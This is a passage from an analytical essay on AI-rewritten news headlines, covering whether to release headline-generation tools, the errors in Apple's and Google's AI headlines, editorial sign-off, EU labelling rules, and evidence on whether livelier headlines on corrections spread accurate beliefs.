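Supporters have some reason to expect this. Satirists and propagandists have always been free to use every trick, so $f$ may already be near its maximum, while fact-checkers start from bland headlines. The readers Chen and colleagues surveyed preferred the fake headlines, which suggests that corrections have more room to improve. But the inequality doesn't account for the fact that deceivers, unlike fact-checkers, can change the story as well as the headline.

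Nobody has measured $f^* - f$. Chen and colleagues tested their system only on verified news, so the claim that accurate publishers would benefit more is plausible but untested.

### What to release

Researchers who build such systems must also decide what to release. Chen and colleagues made PANCO public, including its forward-reference labels, although it is the part of their work that others would find hardest to rebuild. Hardware is little obstacle, since training the full system takes about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory and the single consumer graphics card used in the small-model study has 24.

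Making PANCO public is useful because anyone can check whether the repeated headlines in the contest data led HonestBait to train on some of its test stories.

Huang and colleagues instead withheld their disinformation generator and released the detectors and the data, a set of 2,256 articles. Detectors trained on these articles were better at recognizing human-written disinformation, gaining between 3.62 and 7.69 points on F1, a score that combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. This gives defenders most of the benefit, but they can't produce new training data when deceivers change their methods.

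*Defending Against Neural Fake News* draws the opposite conclusion about generators. It argues for releasing strong ones because, in its tests, the best detector of articles generated by Grover was Grover itself, with 92% accuracy. The argument works for a detector looking for one known model's writing. It is weaker for headlines, because a dozen words offer few traces of who or what wrote them, and it doesn't help with a true-sounding headline on a false article.

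Withholding PANCO made more sense in 2022, when a model that could write fluent propaganda was hard to get. Anyone can now download a general model that will write a forward reference when asked, so withholding PANCO today would probably protect very little. Whoever builds the next such system might still reasonably withhold a scorer trained on private click data, because outsiders can't easily reproduce it.

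*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of researchers to develop a definition of dual use for language technology and a checklist that conferences could add to their ethics reviews. The definition covers intentional, harmful reuse, so it includes DCWeekly's rewriting but not the invented death toll in El and Zou's experiment, which nobody intended. A review limited to dual use would therefore miss the failure that a well-meaning newsroom is most likely to cause.

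Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual Use Issues in the Field of Natural Language Generation*, reports a survey of specialists who work on systems that generate text. Only 23 people answered, and he says they are presumably not representative. The survey is useful as a collection of concerns, but we can't use it to judge how most researchers weigh openness against misuse, let alone whether a given release has done harm.

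### What a specialized tool adds

The strength of the dual-use objection depends on how much a system like HonestBait adds to what a deceiver can already do with a general model. HonestBait's headlines were only slightly more attractive than ProphetNet's. Current general models write far better than ProphetNet, and nobody has published a comparison between one of them and HonestBait. It's quite possible that the general model's headlines would be more attractive. If so, releasing HonestBait wouldn't help deceivers, but fact-checkers would have no reason to use it either.

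An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could collect corrections, invent false stories about harmless matters, and give each one three headlines: one written by a person, one by a general model given a one-line instruction, and one by the specialized system. They would show the headlines to people in a simulated feed, record which articles they open and what they believe afterwards, and then tell them which stories were false. The researchers would need about 14,700 independent views of each kind of headline to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 10% to 11%. If the specialized system's headlines outperform the general model's on the false stories, the tool adds to the danger, but if they do so only on the corrections, the case for releasing it becomes much stronger.

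Systems trained on large records of real clicks, like Baidu's, are the most likely to show an advantage. A general model has no such record of a particular audience. Most deceivers have none either, but a state-run outlet with enough readers could collect one.

DCWeekly, the Iranian operation and whoever made the fake Tagesschau post all used general models, which suggests that deceivers haven't felt the need for anything more specialized. But investigators found the Iranian operation because it used ChatGPT, and OpenAI can examine how people use its service. Somebody running a headline system on a home computer to deceive people would leave no such record, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody is doing this.

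## The case for leaving headlines to editors

A company can put a false headline under a newspaper's name without meaning to deceive anyone. Editors who want to keep control of headlines regard each one as a claim that the publisher makes to everyone who sees it, including people who never open the article. If the headline is false, readers will blame the publisher, which will have to correct it. These editors therefore think nobody else should change a headline without the publisher's knowledge, even if most changes are improvements.

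Technology companies apply much the same principle to other people's work. Apple tells Apple News publishers that they are responsible for the accuracy of everything they publish there, whether or not AI produced it, and that they should correct errors promptly and openly. *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on AI-generated content now asks websites to check facts by hand before publishing, including in titles. Yet both companies have shown readers AI-written headlines that no editor at the publication had approved.

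### Artifact and Apple's notification summaries

Artifact, a news app from the co-founders of Instagram, began rewriting clickbait headlines in 2023. A user could flag a headline, and OpenAI's GPT-4 would write a more informative one. In the company's example, the original headline announced a new AI model and added "you'll never believe what it can do". The replacement named the model, CoDi, and explained that it translates between text, pictures, audio and video. According to Gizmodo's *Artifact’s AI Will Rewrite Clickbaity Headlines, Though Don’t You Dare Rework Mine*, an icon would mark each changed headline. If enough users flagged the same headline, everybody could get the new version, and the company planned to have people review some of these rewrites first.

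Artifact broke the editors' rule by rewriting headlines without publishers' permission. But it showed each new headline first to the reader who had requested it, marked the change with an icon, and added human review as the audience grew. Artifact closed in 2024, and the much larger products that followed took fewer of these precautions.

Apple's feature combined several alerts from an app into a short summary on the phone's screen. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a summary containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained, because the alert seemed to come from its app. The same feature turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024) used this example to argue that it is irresponsible to leave such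 summaries to a language model without human review. He understood that the model was a small one running on the phone.

Apple did not respond to the BBC until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Users could report bad summaries, but Apple did not disclose how many reports it had received, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). After further errors, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes a demand from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, that the summaries stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no newsroom could meet with human writers either.

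The summaries came back with iOS 26 in 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users can turn them on or off separately for news apps, and that the text appears in italics with a note that Apple Intelligence wrote it. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the warning beside the news setting: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The warning is honest, but readers can only verify a summary by opening the article, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

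The errors may have become rarer. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps, but couldn't recall any since news summaries returned. He also found no reports of new controversies. When a company publishes no error rate, people have to rely on evidence like this one person's memory.

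### Google's headlines in Discover and Search

Discover is a feed of recommended articles in the Google app and on the home screens of many Android phones. An analysis of more than 400 publishers found that its share of the traffic they get from Google had risen from 37% to about 68%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search*. In December 2025, the technology site The Verge noticed that Discover was giving articles AI-written headlines, many of them about four words long. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) and The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* list examples, including these:

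| What the published headline told readers | Google's version | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valve's Steam Machine resembles a console but is unlikely to have a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" | The article did not reveal the price |
| A graphics card had outsold Nvidia's whole RTX 50 series at one German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One shop's sales became a general victory |
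| Baldur's Gate 3 players had found a way to build an army of unkillable children | "BG3 players exploit children" | Without the context of a video game trick, it sounds like an accusation of abuse |

The headline "Steam Machine price revealed" is unfaithful to its article, which doesn't give the price. It also works as clickbait, because it makes readers want to know the price. The Decoder points out that Google's own rules for Discover are against clickbait.

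Google at first called this "a small UI experiment", but in January 2026 it told The Verge that the headlines were now a feature. That month Discover showed "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a link to a PCMag article. The Federal Communications Commission had banned new foreign-made drones in December. The Commerce Department then withdrew a separate proposal to restrict Chinese drones, but the ban stayed in force, as TechRadar's *DJI and other drone companies get a partial reprieve in the US* explains. In the PCMag article, Jim Fisher had asked whether the government had dropped the ban and answered "No." Fisher, interviewed in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026), thinks Google should use the headline a person wrote or the summaries that publications already supply to search engines.

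Google denies rewriting anyone's headline. It says that each AI headline belongs to a "trending topic" covered by several websites, reflects information from all of them, and "performs well for user satisfaction". That distinction would be reasonable if readers could see it, but the card carries the picture of whichever outlet comes first, and tapping the picture opens that outlet's article. To tell the card from an ordinary news item, a reader has to notice signs such as extra icons at the top and a missing "Follow" button, according to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026). Google put its notice that AI can make mistakes behind a "See more" button, as 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* reports. User satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy, since someone who saw the drone headline and scrolled on could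 have been satisfied but misinformed.

In March 2026, The Verge found that Google was also rewriting some of its headlines in search results. One headline described trying a "cheat on everything" AI tool that "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The new version isn't false, but it omits the verdict and, as heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) observes, sounds more like marketing. Another headline joked that Microsoft was renaming its Copilot assistant "in the most Microsoft way possible". Google's replacement was "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

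Google replied that it has used automated systems to write titles in Search for many years. That is true, and one analysis of more than 80,000 page titles found that Google had changed 61% of them. Those older systems took their wording from the page or from links to it. Search Engine Journal reports that the Copilot phrase appeared nowhere in the article. Google says a language model generated the phrase from text on the page, which is compatible with that report because a model can paraphrase.

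Google told the Columbia Journalism Review (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026) that it had no plans to roll out the Search version but would run similar experiments in future. Publishers have reason to be wary, because the Discover headlines went from a small experiment to a feature in about a month.

Discover has since moved further from publishers' headlines. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google began replacing some publishers' links there with AI-written summaries of related stories. One summary covered 14 outlets' stories about Jennifer Lopez appearing at an Ariana Grande concert. Nicola Agius, who works on search and Discover for the publisher Reach, could open only one of the stories, although the outlets had taken different angles. In August, *Personalize the content you see on Search,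 Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) announced new ways for readers to choose their preferred sources. By October, Google was advertising for staff to generate and recommend AI content for Discover, according to *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026).

None of these products was built to correct misinformation. Artifact's was meant to remove clickbait, Apple's to save space, and Google's to make stories easier to take in, match searches and encourage engagement. The known errors are the ones journalists noticed, often in headlines on their own articles, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other headlines were fine, so we can't infer from these cases how often a careful system would go wrong when rewriting a few corrections a day. They do show how much damage a low error rate can do at scale. If a service rewrote a million headlines a day and got one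 in a thousand wrong, it would publish a thousand bad headlines daily under the names of publishers who hadn't seen them.

### Sign-off by a named editor

More than any other safeguard, editors want a person who has read the article to approve each headline and put their name to the decision. This person can catch problems that comparing texts would miss. For example, an editor should see at once that the Eastbrook headline about lead, though true, revives the rumor about the water. In the study of climate skeptics, a professional fact-checker rejected 40% of the headlines that had passed all the earlier checks.

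Delay is a weak objection to having editors review headlines at a fact-checking site, even though false stories spread fast. If the site publishes ten corrections a day and each headline takes five minutes to check, the work takes less than an hour. The site can also publish each correction immediately under a plain headline, then replace the headline once somebody has approved a better one.

The objection is much stronger for Google, because reviewing a million headlines a day at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. An editor would reply that Google doesn't need to write headlines, since the publishers already have. A company that insists on rewriting them could at least have people review the ones with the largest audiences first, as Artifact planned to do.

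Sign-off fails to catch errors when the reviewer is careless or too trusting. The New York Times published a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he hadn't used. Tobitt (2026) describes many other cases in *AI in journalism* where AI errors or invented authors got past professional editors. The same could happen with headlines. HonestBait generated a headline saying that experts had called a cancer blood test a scam. It looks good beside the headlines from rival systems, and a busy editor choosing the best of five suggestions might well pick it. The editor has to compare the headline with the article, and should be free to reject all five.

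### Consent, and editors who write clickbait

Editors also want publishers to be able to refuse a rewrite. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's documentation on search titles includes no way to opt out. Publishers have to search for a headline themselves to find out whether Google has changed it.

A fact-checker can meet this demand when it rewrites its own headlines. A newsroom that took suggestions from HonestBait and had an editor approve the result would satisfy both supporters of rewriting and defenders of editorial control. The two sides disagree only when a platform rewrites someone else's headline.

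Platforms can reply that editors are bad at keeping headlines accurate. Gizmodo's reporter admitted that pressure for traffic has produced a great many potentially misleading headlines. Hollister, an editor at The Verge, found that Google had left alone a Screen Rant headline offering a free download of the game *Star Wars Outlaws*, available for less than 24 hours. The offer was a single copy for one UK resident. Headlines written by people also caused confusion about the drone ban. PCMag's article warned that some reports on the Commerce Department's decision had misleading headlines, and DroneLife (2026) had to explain that a Reuters headline referred to a proposal that had never become a rule.

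The objection defeats any claim that editors are reliably more accurate than machines. Nobody seems to have compared the two fairly, by having people check human and AI headlines against their articles without knowing which are which. But the editors' main argument is about responsibility. Reuters can correct a Reuters headline, and readers who think it misleading know whom to blame. PCMag could only complain about "US reverses foreign drone ban". This responsibility is worth less when a publisher profits from misleading headlines and never corrects them.

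An absolute right to refuse rewrites would also protect the worst publishers. The site that wrote "you'll never believe what it can do" had a strong commercial reason to reject Artifact's clearer version. A sensible compromise is to require consent when the new headline looks like the publisher's own, but not when a reader asks for an alternative and can see both versions. The browser extension that Jahanbakhsh and her colleagues built, which lets readers change headlines, is closer to a reader annotating an article than to a platform attributing its own words to a newspaper.

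### Logs and corrections

A useful log would record the original headline and, for each version shown, the model and instructions that produced it, who approved it, and how many people saw it. Without the last figure, nobody can judge how serious an error was.

Logs can also reveal problems that reviewing one headline at a time would miss. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports a test in which Apple's model summarized 200 generated news stories. The model mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was white, 64% when the character was Black, and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. Any one of those summaries might be accurate, and an editor could reasonably approve it, because the unequal treatment appears only in the totals.

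Headlines are harder to correct than articles, because a note at the bottom of the article won't reach people who scrolled past a false headline. A platform can often correct a headline more effectively than a newspaper, because it may know which users it showed the headline to and could show them a correction. Editors could reasonably require this before agreeing to let a platform rewrite their headlines.

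### Labels and the EU's AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies to organizations that use AI to generate or alter text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they are exempt only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026.

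Suppose a newspaper in Ireland uses a language model to rewrite the headline of a correction. If an editor checks the headline and the paper takes responsibility for it, the law does not require a label. If the software publishes the headline automatically, the law requires a label because nobody reviewed the text, even though the paper still has editorial responsibility. This gives newsrooms a practical reason to adopt the sign-off that editors already want.

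The rule is harder to apply to platforms. A Discover headline about a government ban seems to fall under it if no person has reviewed the headline, but lawyers could argue about whether the price of a games console is a matter of public interest, or whether Apple "publishes" a summary that one phone generates for its owner. Where the duty applies, Article 50(5) requires a clear disclosure by the time the reader first sees the text, so a notice behind a "See more" button would be hard to defend.

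Labelling headlines as AI-generated can reduce trust in them, which matters for corrections in particular. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seem to have taken the "AI-generated" label to mean that AI had written everything without human supervision.

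A fact-checker who labels a true correction "AI-generated" may therefore persuade fewer people to believe it. A more specific label might partly remedy this. "An editor approved this AI-suggested headline" gives readers less reason to assume that no human checked it, though that exact wording would need to be tested.

A later experiment found no such penalty. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it. This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because a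 full argument gives readers something to judge besides its source, and "expert AI model" is a flattering description. Altay and Gilardi's experiments are a closer match for bare headlines.

Labels also do little about the error itself. "Netanyahu arrested" would be just as false in italics.

### When tailoring becomes manipulation

Giving different groups different headlines raises a question of consent for readers too. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. By this account, tailoring becomes manipulative when it depends on the reader not noticing it and exploits a fear, a prejudice or some other vulnerability.

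Suppose the Eastbrook newspaper shows people in older houses the headline "Live in an Older Eastbrook Home? Your Pipes May Matter More Than the Town's Water". The headline makes clear why the story concerns them, and few would mind learning that their neighbors got a different version. Now suppose the newspaper shows people who distrust the council "What the Council Isn't Telling You About Eastbrook's Water". That headline uses their suspicion to get a click, implies a cover-up that the article doesn't report, and would be much less effective if readers knew why they were shown it.

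The headlines for climate skeptics fall between these. A headline that presents an article about climate change as one about storm forecasting leaves out what a skeptic would have used to decide whether to read it. Bago and his colleagues could answer that the article is accurate and that the skeptic's habit of avoiding the subject is itself a poor way to decide. But the influence is still hidden, even if well intended, and a skeptic who discovered it might trust the next correction less.

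One practical test is whether people who each read only one version of a headline would come away with compatible beliefs about what happened. The storm headline passes because it leaves out the climate without denying its role. The rewritten headline about satellite images and sea level does worse because it drops the original's statement that climate science is sound.

Passing that test doesn't make the targeting acceptable, because a platform may have guessed a reader's politics from their behavior without asking. Readers who choose their own topics and sources have at least agreed to some tailoring. A newspaper could go further by letting anyone see the other versions of a headline and why they got theirs. An editor shouldn't approve a version that works only if readers can't see this information.

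## Do more attractive headlines spread accurate beliefs?

A livelier headline on a correction will leave more people with accurate beliefs only if it attracts more clicks, the people who click read the article, and the article changes what they believe. The change also has to last, and readers must not end up trusting the publication less. There is good evidence about clicks, but much less about the other conditions.

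### What headline experiments show about clicks

The best evidence comes from Upworthy's headline tests. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, and the site showed each visitor one of them at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 of these experiments in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

Wording can greatly change how often people click on a headline. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports a test of headlines for a story about fracking in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, or 0.56%. A headline that called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" got 34 clicks from 2,734 views, or 1.24%. The second headline was almost certainly an exaggeration, and its click rate was more than twice as high, though part of that lead may have been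 luck because both headlines got so few clicks.

Averages over many tests are more reliable, and they show smaller effects. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of the tests, with more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a negative word brought in about three more readers for every 10,000 views. Upworthy assigned headlines at random but not individual words, so headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways. The most common negative word was "wrong", which a fact-checker can often use honestly.

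Forward reference also has some support. Matias (2024) summarizes an analysis of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines in which third-person pronouns such as "she" and "they" raised the click rate. However, some of these pronouns refer to a person the headline has already named, so they are not forward references.

Between June 2013 and January 2014, a caching fault probably made Upworthy show everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. This may have affected 7,004 tests in the archive, or 22%. In a formal correction, Matias and colleagues advise researchers to leave these tests out when studying cause and effect. Robertson and her colleagues did so and got nearly identical results.

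Robertson and colleagues also found that click rates fell as Upworthy got older. They suggest that the site's style worked best while the style was new. If so, a fact-checker's first livelier headlines may get more clicks than its later ones.

Experiments with recruited participants are less encouraging. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) varied the headline of a single story so that each version had only one clickbait feature, such as a question, a list or the word "this". Clickbait aroused no more curiosity than plain headlines, as in the Engaging News Project's earlier experiment. The researchers point out that people in experiments don't browse normally. They also suspect that studies disagree because their definitions of clickbait differ. When they ran four automatic clickbait detectors on the same headlines, all four agreed only 47%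 of the time.

### Language models that choose between headlines

Testing headlines means showing the weaker ones to thousands of people. Ye and colleagues asked whether a language model could instead predict which headline would get the highest click rate. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and GPT-4 was right 37.85% of the time when simply asked. Llama 3, with extra training on Upworthy's results, did best, but it was right only 46.86% of the time. Current models may do better.

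Their system, LOLA, therefore treats the model's prediction as a starting point that real clicks can overrule. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 1%, and LOLA counts this as 1,000 imaginary views with 10 clicks. If the first 500 real views bring another 10 clicks, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{10 + 10}{1{,}000 + 500} = 1.33\%,$$

whereas the real views alone would suggest 2%. LOLA then favors headlines that have a high estimate or that it has shown too rarely to rule out. As real views accumulate, the prediction matters less.

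Ye and colleagues replayed Upworthy's data to compare LOLA with Upworthy's own method, which was to run a test and then show everyone the winner. LOLA got 8 to 9% more clicks when there were few views and 4 to 5% more when there were many. The clicks came from real readers, but the replay doesn't show that LOLA works on a live site. LOLA also chooses only among headlines that editors have written, and it chooses by clicks alone, so in the fracking test it would have favored the headline about Yoko Ono.

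For headlines that a model writes itself, the best live result is still Baidu's, where the click rate rose by 2.57%.

### How news outlets rewrite headlines for Twitter

News outlets often rewrite their own headlines when they post articles on social media. Park, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *How-to Present News on Social Media*, compared tweets from 2018 with the headlines of the articles they linked to. Because they had no experimental data, they matched tweets about similar articles. For each outlet, a model estimated from an article's text how likely the outlet was to edit the headline, and they compared each edited tweet with five unedited ones whose articles had similar estimates. They used the same method to compare clickbait tweets with plain ones for articles whose original headline was plain.

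The table gives the average change in retweets and likes per tweet.

| Outlet | Editing the headline: retweets / likes | Turning a plain headline into a clickbait tweet: retweets / likes |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +56 / +78 | +32 / +70 |
| The Economist | +13 / +17 | +7 / +8 |
| Fox News | +26 / +78 | +15 / +88 |
| BuzzFeed | +14 / +50 | Not reported |
| HuffPost | −12 / −24 | +5 / +27 |
| ClickHole | −104 / −481 | −17 / −94 |

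Clickbait tweets got more engagement than other tweets for four outlets and less for ClickHole, a satirical site. Fox News gained from clickbait overall, but when Park and colleagues analyzed its politics and entertainment stories separately, clickbait seemed to reduce engagement in both.

These were real users, but they weren't randomly assigned. Social media editors may put more effort into tweets about stories they expect to do well, and matching on the article's text can't fully correct for that. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often HuffPost edited its headlines, and one of them would leave only about four unedited tweets for comparison. Above all, retweets and likes don't measure clicks. Many people share links they haven't opened, so a tweet can spread widely without bringing the article many readers.

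### The missing test on corrections

None of these studies tested corrections. The 2019 proposal to put clickbait headlines on reliable health articles came closest. Bhowmik and colleagues planned to show people recruited online the same articles under plain and clickbait headlines, then ask whether they would click, share or discuss the articles, whether they believed them, and how the headlines made them feel. They appear not to have published any results. There also appears to be no published field test of livelier headlines on fact-checks, although a fact-checking site with enough visitors could run one in a few weeks. HonestBait's lead over human headlines can't substitute for such a test because it was based on judges' stated wish to read.

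Two members of the health team, Md Main Uddin Rony and Naeemul Hassan, later worked on research that gives less support to the idea, including the experiments by Molina and colleagues. *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (Rony, 2025), a dissertation Hassan supervised, tested repairing misleading headlines by adding signs of uncertainty, restoring missing context or removing emotional language. Among 399 participants, the repairs made headlines more credible and helped people interpret them correctly, and removing emotional language helped most. Rony found no loss of engagement, which he measured by what people said they would do and which headline they picked.

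This suggests that a calmer headline needn't lose readers. But each headline had six versions, so there were only about 66 people per version if he divided them evenly. That is far too few to detect a drop in clicks from, say, 1.2% to 1.0%.

### From clicking to believing

Upworthy's records show who clicked but not whether they read the article. One reader Rony interviewed said he leaves as soon as an article disappoints him. At Baidu, total reading and viewing time rose by only about a third as much as the click rate.

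Reading an article doesn't guarantee much change in belief either. In the experiment by Bago and his colleagues, reading one climate article changed people's beliefs by only one or two points out of 100. Ecker and his colleagues found with their burglary headlines that a misleading headline can keep influencing people after they read the article.

People who never click can still come to believe what a headline claims. In *You won't believe it!*, Béna, Rouard and Corneille (2023) showed 241 Americans a set of statements, half of them false and some written as clickbait. One opened with "The POPE DOESN'T WANT THIS INFORMATION TO LEAK" and claimed that the Vatican has the world's highest crime rate. Participants then judged neutral versions of these statements, mixed with new ones, as true or false. They were more likely to call a statement true if they had already seen it, though the effect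 was smaller for statements they had seen as clickbait. In a second experiment with 291 people, repeated clickbait statements also seemed truer than new ones.

A correction whose headline repeats the rumor can make the rumor more believable, because familiar claims tend to seem true. For example, the headline "Is Eastbrook's Water Poisoned?" makes the idea of poisoned water a little more familiar to everyone who scrolls past.

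### Headlines that begin with "Shocking!"

Sensational wording affects belief differently at first than it does later. In *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (*Communication Research*, 2025), Xiaoyu Zhou and four colleagues tested headlines that open with words such as "Warning!" or "Shocking!" Petrova describes their five experiments, all with Chinese participants and true health news, in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (2025).

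In the first experiment, 503 people rated headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", with or without "Shocking!" in front. Those who saw the sensational version believed it less. After 54 days, everybody rated the headlines again without the opening word, and belief had risen among those who had first seen the sensational version. The same pattern appeared in the other experiments, which used a delay of two weeks, even when people had read a full article.

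Zhou and colleagues explain this as a sleeper effect. A reader takes "Shocking!" as a sign of poor journalism and discounts the claim, then later remembers the claim but no longer connects it with the reason for doubting it. In a later experiment, belief rose even among people whom the researchers reminded of the original headline. This makes a simpler explanation of the first experiment less likely, namely that the headline looked more believable at the second rating because "Shocking!" was gone.

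As Petrova describes the results, belief recovered from an early loss. That doesn't mean it ended up higher than it would have with a plain headline, so the results don't give fact-checkers a reason to write "Shocking!" Corrections also often have to persuade people at once, while the rumor is spreading.

Petrova also raises a possibility that should worry fact-checkers more, which is that a warning label may fade from memory as "Shocking!" does, while the false claim it was attached to remains. If so, some people who read "False: Eastbrook's Water Is Poisoned" may remember only the rumor a month later. "Eastbrook's Water Supply Is Clean" is safer in this respect, because anyone who remembers only part of it will probably remember something true.

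### Clickbait and trust in the outlet

Zhou's team measured belief in claims, but a publication also has to consider its reputation. The evidence on whether attractive headlines harm it is mixed. In one experiment, clickbait headlines reduced the source's credibility, especially for sources that people already distrusted. In another, which used Hindi news, clickbait did not affect credibility. Molina and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers rated question headlines as slightly lower in quality than plain ones.

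All of these effects come from brief exposure, but a reputation depends on what readers encounter over months. Rony interviewed 12 readers, who described learning to avoid sites that had misled them. One said she would probably read a source less if she felt it was trying to mislead her, but might eventually forget and return. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, so it remains a hypothesis to test. Losing readers' trust matters especially to fact-checkers, because a fact-check is useful only to people who trust whoever wrote it.

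### A simulation that favors reliable news

Supporters of rewriting could draw on a more general argument that promoting true news does more good than fighting false news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated 1,000 people who encounter news items and either accept or reject them. A score rises with each reliable item that people accept and falls with each piece of misinformation they accept. On average, it works out as

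$$S = 100\,[(1-m)\,B_r - m\,B_m],$$

where $m$ is the share of news that is misinformation, $B_r$ is the share of reliable news that people accept and $B_m$ is the share of misinformation they accept.

The starting values are 5% for $m$, 60% for $B_r$ and 30% for $B_m$, which give a score of 55.5. If nobody accepted any misinformation, the score would rise only to 57.0, because misinformation is so rare in the simulation. Raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 62% would increase it slightly more, to 57.4.

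Acerbi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a gain of one percentage point in acceptance of reliable news does as much as eliminating belief in misinformation. Their own formula gives about 1.6 points, and one point is enough only if misinformation makes up less than about 3.2% of the news. Their conclusion still holds, because 1.6 points is also a small change.

This result depends more heavily on the assumptions. Acerbi and colleagues took the acceptance rates from experiments, and they acknowledge in an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, that researchers had picked most of the headlines by hand. One study avoided this by using popular new stories from low-quality sources. Its participants accepted 57% of true news and 37% of fake news, and using those rates wouldn't change the result much.

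The 5% figure for misinformation matters more. It covers only news from sources known for publishing falsehoods, so every headline from a respectable outlet counts as reliable, including the one that suggested a vaccine had killed a doctor. It also leaves out group chats, memes and people's own posts. An article on the Pulitzer Center's website describes a survey of 150 misinformation experts, who often disagreed about what counts as misinformation. If the definition included misleading headlines from mainstream outlets, $m$ could be much higher.

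The simulation also treats all items as equally important, so accepting a weather report helps as much as accepting that a fake cancer cure doesn't work. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable item could counter each piece of dangerous misinformation, and its benefit would then equal the harm the misinformation does. This argument holds only if the correction reaches the people who believed the falsehood.

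Even if every assumption holds, the simulation only weakly supports headline rewriting, because it models whether people accept the news they see, while livelier headlines are meant to get more people to read an article. If a livelier headline makes people trust the article less, as "Shocking!" does at first, it lowers $B_r$, the quantity that matters most in the simulation. The simulation better supports Rony's calmer headlines.

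### Readers gained and viewers misled

Suppose 100,000 people see the headline of a correction, and rewriting the headline raises the click rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. The correction gains 200 readers. But if the new headline also gives 1% of those who see it a false belief they wouldn't otherwise have had, it misleads 1,000 people, five for every reader gained. The article will correct few of these false beliefs, because only about 12 of the people misled will open it if they click as often as everyone else.

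Let $\Delta$ be the rise in the click rate, $q$ the share of viewers the new headline misleads, and $v$ the value of one extra reader compared with the harm of misleading one viewer. Rewriting does more good than harm when

$$v\,\Delta > q.$$

In this example, $\Delta$ is 0.2% and $q$ is 1%, so the benefit of an extra reader would have to be more than five times the harm of a misled viewer. If the benefit and harm are equal, the headline can mislead at most one viewer in 500 before it does more harm than good. The table shows this limit for gains of different sizes, starting from a click rate of 1%.

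| Relative rise in click rate | Extra readers per 100,000 viewers | Rewriting does net harm if it misleads more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as for one negative word at Upworthy | 23 | 1 viewer in about 4,300 |
| 2.57%, as in Baidu's live test | 26 | 1 viewer in about 3,900 |
| 20%, as in the example | 200 | 1 viewer in 500 |
| 100%, a doubling | 1,000 | 1 viewer in 100 |

If a rewritten headline attracts as few extra readers as adding a single negative word does, almost any misleading effect outweighs the benefit. Counting each extra reader as a full success also overstates the benefit, because one article tends to change people's minds very little.

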